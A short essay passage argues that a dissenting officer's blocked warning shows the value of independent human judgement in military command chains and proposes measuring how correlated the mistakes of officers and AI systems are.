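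Siman-Tov's warning is also evidence for keeping people in the chain. He had the same training and reports as his colleagues and still reached a different conclusion, whereas exact copies of a program given the same reports would rarely disagree. The chain did not benefit from this because one superior was able to block his report. To benefit from independent judgement, a force has to give dissenters, whether officers or AI agents, a second way to reach senior commanders.

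An armed force could measure the independence of its officers the way Kohli measured the independence of models. It could give ten officers and ten AI systems the same few hundred planning problems, without letting them confer, and count how often they make the same mistakes. If ten officers from one academy were equivalent to only two independent judges, the force could gain more from adding one officer with a different background than from adding ten more from the same academy.
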